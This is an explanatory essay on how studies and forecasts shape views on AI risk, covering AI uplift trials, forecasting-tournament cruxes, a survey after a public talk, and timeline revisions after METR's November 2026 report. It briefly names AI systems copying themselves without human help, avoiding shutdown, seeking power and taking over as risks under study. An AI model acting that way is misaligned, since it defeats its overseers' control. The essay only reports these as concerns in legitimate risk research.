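METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published in November 2026, describes a trial in which nobody had to give up AI, so fewer people had a reason to refuse to take part. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a newer model, Claude Fable 5, or an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with the older one reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because the study compares only these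 two models on a single task, it cannot show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

### Three things an experiment can establish

An experiment can show that something is possible, estimate how large an effect is on average, or show that an effect is absent or too small to matter. These need very different amounts of evidence.

Nine novices in the laboratory trial completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI. Those five show that some untrained people can do this work in eight weeks using only the internet, if somebody supplies the laboratory and materials. One success is enough to show that something is possible, so this finding doesn't need a larger trial. A failure proves much less, because a more determined or better-prepared person might have succeeded.

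Estimating an average effect takes many participants, or many events if the outcome is uncommon. The table compares the main trials with the Women's Health Initiative's trial of the combined pill.

| | Combined hormone pill | Novices in the laboratory | Programmers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16,608 | 153 | 16, with 246 tasks |
| Main outcome | Heart attack or death from heart disease | Success at three core tasks | Time to finish a task |
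| Number of events | 286 | 9 | Does not apply |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 1.19 (1.02–1.39) |
| Treatment tested | One pill at a fixed dose | Models available in mid-2025, with two added during the trial | Models available in early 2025 |

The upper end of the hormone trial's interval is 1.6 times the lower end, compared with 11 times in the laboratory trial. Sixteen programmers were enough for a fairly narrow interval because each did many tasks both with and without AI, and because every task gave a completion time, whereas for most novices the only result recorded was a failure. But 16 people who knew their projects unusually well are a weak basis for conclusions about programmers in general.

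A trial can show that an effect is absent only if it is precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter. The hormone trial could do this for the promised heart benefit. The laboratory trial makes a gain of more than about 2.6 times unlikely, but it does not rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti considers finding enough skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

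Researchers cannot count AI catastrophes in a trial the way heart attacks were counted in the hormone trial, because they can neither cause catastrophes nor wait for enough to happen. Even after a perfect laboratory trial, people would still have to judge how much novices' skill matters compared with their motives, their access to materials and the chance that somebody stops them.

The largest difference is that Prempro's ingredients stayed the same throughout its trial, so each year of follow-up made the answer to the original question more precise. AI developers released four leading models during the laboratory trial alone. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models partway through, the second with only five days left. When they published the results in February 2026, the models participants had used were at least six months old. Repeating the trial with newer models would answer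 a different question, and the average of the two results would not describe any model in use.

Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies apply to each new model. This would work for models a company controls, because it can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, but not for models anyone can download, which the company cannot take back. The results for people without AI should stay valid longer. The 6.6 percent success rate in the internet group depends on novices, laboratories and websites, which change more slowly than models, so later researchers can use it to plan their trials.

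A finding of danger would also stay valid longer than a finding of safety. If the mid-2025 models had greatly helped novices, later models would probably have helped them at least as much, because new models seldom lose abilities. The finding that they helped little could fail to hold for the next release.

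## What forecasters say one study would do to their views on AI risk

After a study changes people's minds, it is hard to tell how much their views would have changed without it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later surveyed forecasters about the novice biology trial, recruited people who disagreed sharply about AI and had them work out in advance which findings would change their views, and by how much.

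### Eight weeks of argument

The project, described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Risk Analysis, 2025), had 22 participants. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Eleven were experts who were worried about this, and the institute found them through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical.

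During April and May 2023 the two camps spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned camp's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Some movement towards the middle was likely anyway, because the institute had picked people for their strong disagreement.

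Each camp could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both camps also expected powerful AI by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would by then outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were also similar, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned camp. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned camp expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

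The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned camp gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

If either camp's view had rested on two or three copied opinions, as in the simple cascade model, eight weeks with well-informed opponents should have weakened it. But the participants mostly exchanged arguments, many of which they probably already knew, so the project is a weak test of how they would respond to new data.

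### How far a forecaster can expect to move

The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100 the most on average. To score a crux, the Forecasting Research Institute needed to know what each person would believe after each possible answer. The institute's *adversarial-collab*, the code and data behind the analysis, contains these conditional forecasts.

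A consistent forecaster cannot expect a study to push the forecast in a particular direction. Anyone who expected to be more worried afterwards would already have a reason to be more worried now. If a study has a probability p of a bad result, then

current forecast = p × (forecast after a bad result) + (1 − p) × (forecast after a good result).

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20 percent and gives a study a 30 percent chance of a bad result, which would raise the forecast to 30 percent. The current forecast should equal the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. The bad result contributes 0.3 × 30, or 9 points, so the good result must contribute the other 11. The forecast after a good result is therefore 11/0.7, or about 16 percent. This gives the forecaster a 30 percent chance of moving up by 10 points and a 70 percent chance of moving down by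 about 4, so the average size of the change is 6 points.

To have this effect, the bad result must be about 1.7 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. One doctor's opinion in the cascade illustration was stronger evidence, with a ratio of 2.33. But few studies that finish by 2030 are likely to reach even 1.7 for what happens by 2100, because so much can happen in between.

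A study that would move a forecast little on average could still change it greatly. Suppose the same person gives another study a 2 percent chance of an alarming result, which would raise the forecast to 60 percent. If the study finds nothing alarming, the forecast falls only to 19.2 percent. The average movement is 1.6 points, so this study scores much worse than the previous one, although it could triple the forecast. The institute has suggested looking separately for such "red and green flags", events that are unlikely but would greatly change one camp's view.

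People with very low forecasts can expect to change them less on average. A forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that could follow a study, weighted by the chance of each result. If a sceptic's forecast is 0.12 percent, a result with a 10 percent chance of happening therefore cannot raise it above 1.2 percent. A sceptic who says a finding would raise it to 10 percent must think that finding has at most a 1.2 percent chance of happening.

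Bringing two camps together is harder than moving either one. If they agree on how likely each answer is, neither expects its forecast to change on average, so the expected gap stays the same. A useful crux is one where they also disagree about the answer. In an invented example, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20 percent and the chance of an alarming finding at 40 percent. The forecast would rise to 26 percent after that finding and fall to 16 percent without it. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent and the chance of the finding at 20 percent, and would rise to 0.3 percent after it. An observer who puts the chance of the finding at 30 percent, halfway between them, should expect the concerned forecaster to end up at 19 percent on average and the sceptic to hardly move. The gap of about 20 points would shrink by about 1 point, or 5 percent.

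The institute itself calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, resolving one of the top cruxes would close 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, again about 5 percent. The effects of several such questions would not simply add up, because the answers are probably related. The institute also noted that if one question could remove most of the disagreement, the camps would probably disagree less already.

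Even if a study would reduce disagreement on average, one of its possible findings could increase it. In the invented example, the alarming finding widens the gap from about 20 percentage points to nearly 26, because the concerned forecaster moves by 6 points and the sceptic by only 0.2. But the sceptic's forecast more than doubles, so the ratio of the concerned forecast to the sceptical one falls from 167 to 87. Whether the two have moved closer therefore depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio.

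### Different evidence for each camp

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were unconvinced by theory but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. The concerned camp would be less worried if AI progressed for years without one.

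Otherwise the camps mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. A larger version of the novice biology trial might therefore matter to a sceptic but not much to someone whose main worry is alignment. Common topics of debate, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years and its progress in many abilities, were weak cruxes.

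Another strong crux for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds. A forecaster in 2023 cannot know what researchers will discover by 2030, but if other careful sceptics have become worried by then, they have probably seen evidence that the forecaster would probably find alarming too. On this reading, the forecaster treats the peers' change of mind as a sign that strong evidence exists rather than as something to imitate, and anyone who reads that evidence can ignore the peers.

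A forecaster who read the same evidence as their peers, found it weak and changed their forecast anyway would be imitating them. That can be sensible, since the peers may have noticed something the forecaster missed. But if everyone in a camp does this, an alarming study could have little effect at first, because each person is waiting for the others. Once two or three respected members changed their forecasts, the rest could follow quickly, and an outsider might mistake this for eleven independent changes of mind.

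The institute's finding fits both explanations. Researchers could separate them by asking participants what they would believe if they had read the evidence and remained unconvinced, but their peers had changed their minds. Eight weeks with the other camp barely changed participants' views, so they did not simply defer to anyone well informed. If they do imitate others, they probably imitate people who already share their outlook.

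### A public talk at Harvard

People with less settled views can change them more in a single evening. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised objections in a discussion with him that lasted about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

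| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The groups had given similar estimates before the event, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers' estimates changed more. People who know little about a subject have good reason to learn more from what they hear, just as new obstetricians responded more to their colleagues than experienced obstetricians did.

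The survey had no comparison group, and the main speaker was one of its authors. The audience had chosen to attend and was unusually worried from the start; AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, far too few to show that experts in general become less worried. The survey also doesn't show whether the changes lasted beyond that evening.

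The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They had heard one advocate's case and some objections to it, but no new experimental results. Several arguments from one speaker can share that speaker's mistakes, so an increase this large may not have been justified.

### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, soon after METR published a report, several forecasters changed their predicted dates for the arrival of powerful AI by years. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

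The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, made one of the largest revisions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and all their coauthors on *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

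Many things influenced Lifland and colleagues, but they called METR's report "the single biggest source". By their calculation, it implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent. A surprise of that size can justify a large revision, but it is also evidence that the model was wrong, and they began looking for its mistakes.

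How surprising the report should be depends on a rough estimate. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounted for 80 percent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its own contribution would be about 1.3-fold, which is much less startling. Outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as doctors trusted the safety board in April 1989 before they could read the results of CAST.

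The AI Futures Project was not alone. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's report, months of debate, AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on how much their researchers use AI.

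These lines of evidence are not fully independent. Patel used Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on automation and from people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. METR's earlier trial of programmers showed how wrong such reports can be. If Anthropic is unusual or its staff are too optimistic, several of the forecasts could be wrong in the same direction. The results in mathematics do not have this problem, although progress there may not carry over fully to AI research.

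Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay, so the two revisions are weaker evidence than two independent judgements. But unlike people in an information cascade, both forecasters published their reasons, so readers can examine them.

These revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive, not how dangerous it will be. On the day METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed, it also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

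An earlier date can still raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Others agree about the urgency but disagree about the dates and the danger. In a debate later that month, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they also disagree about how reassuring it is that current AI systems mostly seem nice, which better measurements of how fast AI is improving would not resolve.

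Faster progress weakens part of the 2023 sceptics' case. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. That makes the sceptics' date of 2450 harder to defend, and anyone whose low forecast depended on such a slow timetable should raise it. But the sceptics and the concerned camp had also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and about whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI. A sceptic could accept the new dates and still disagree with the concerned camp on both points.
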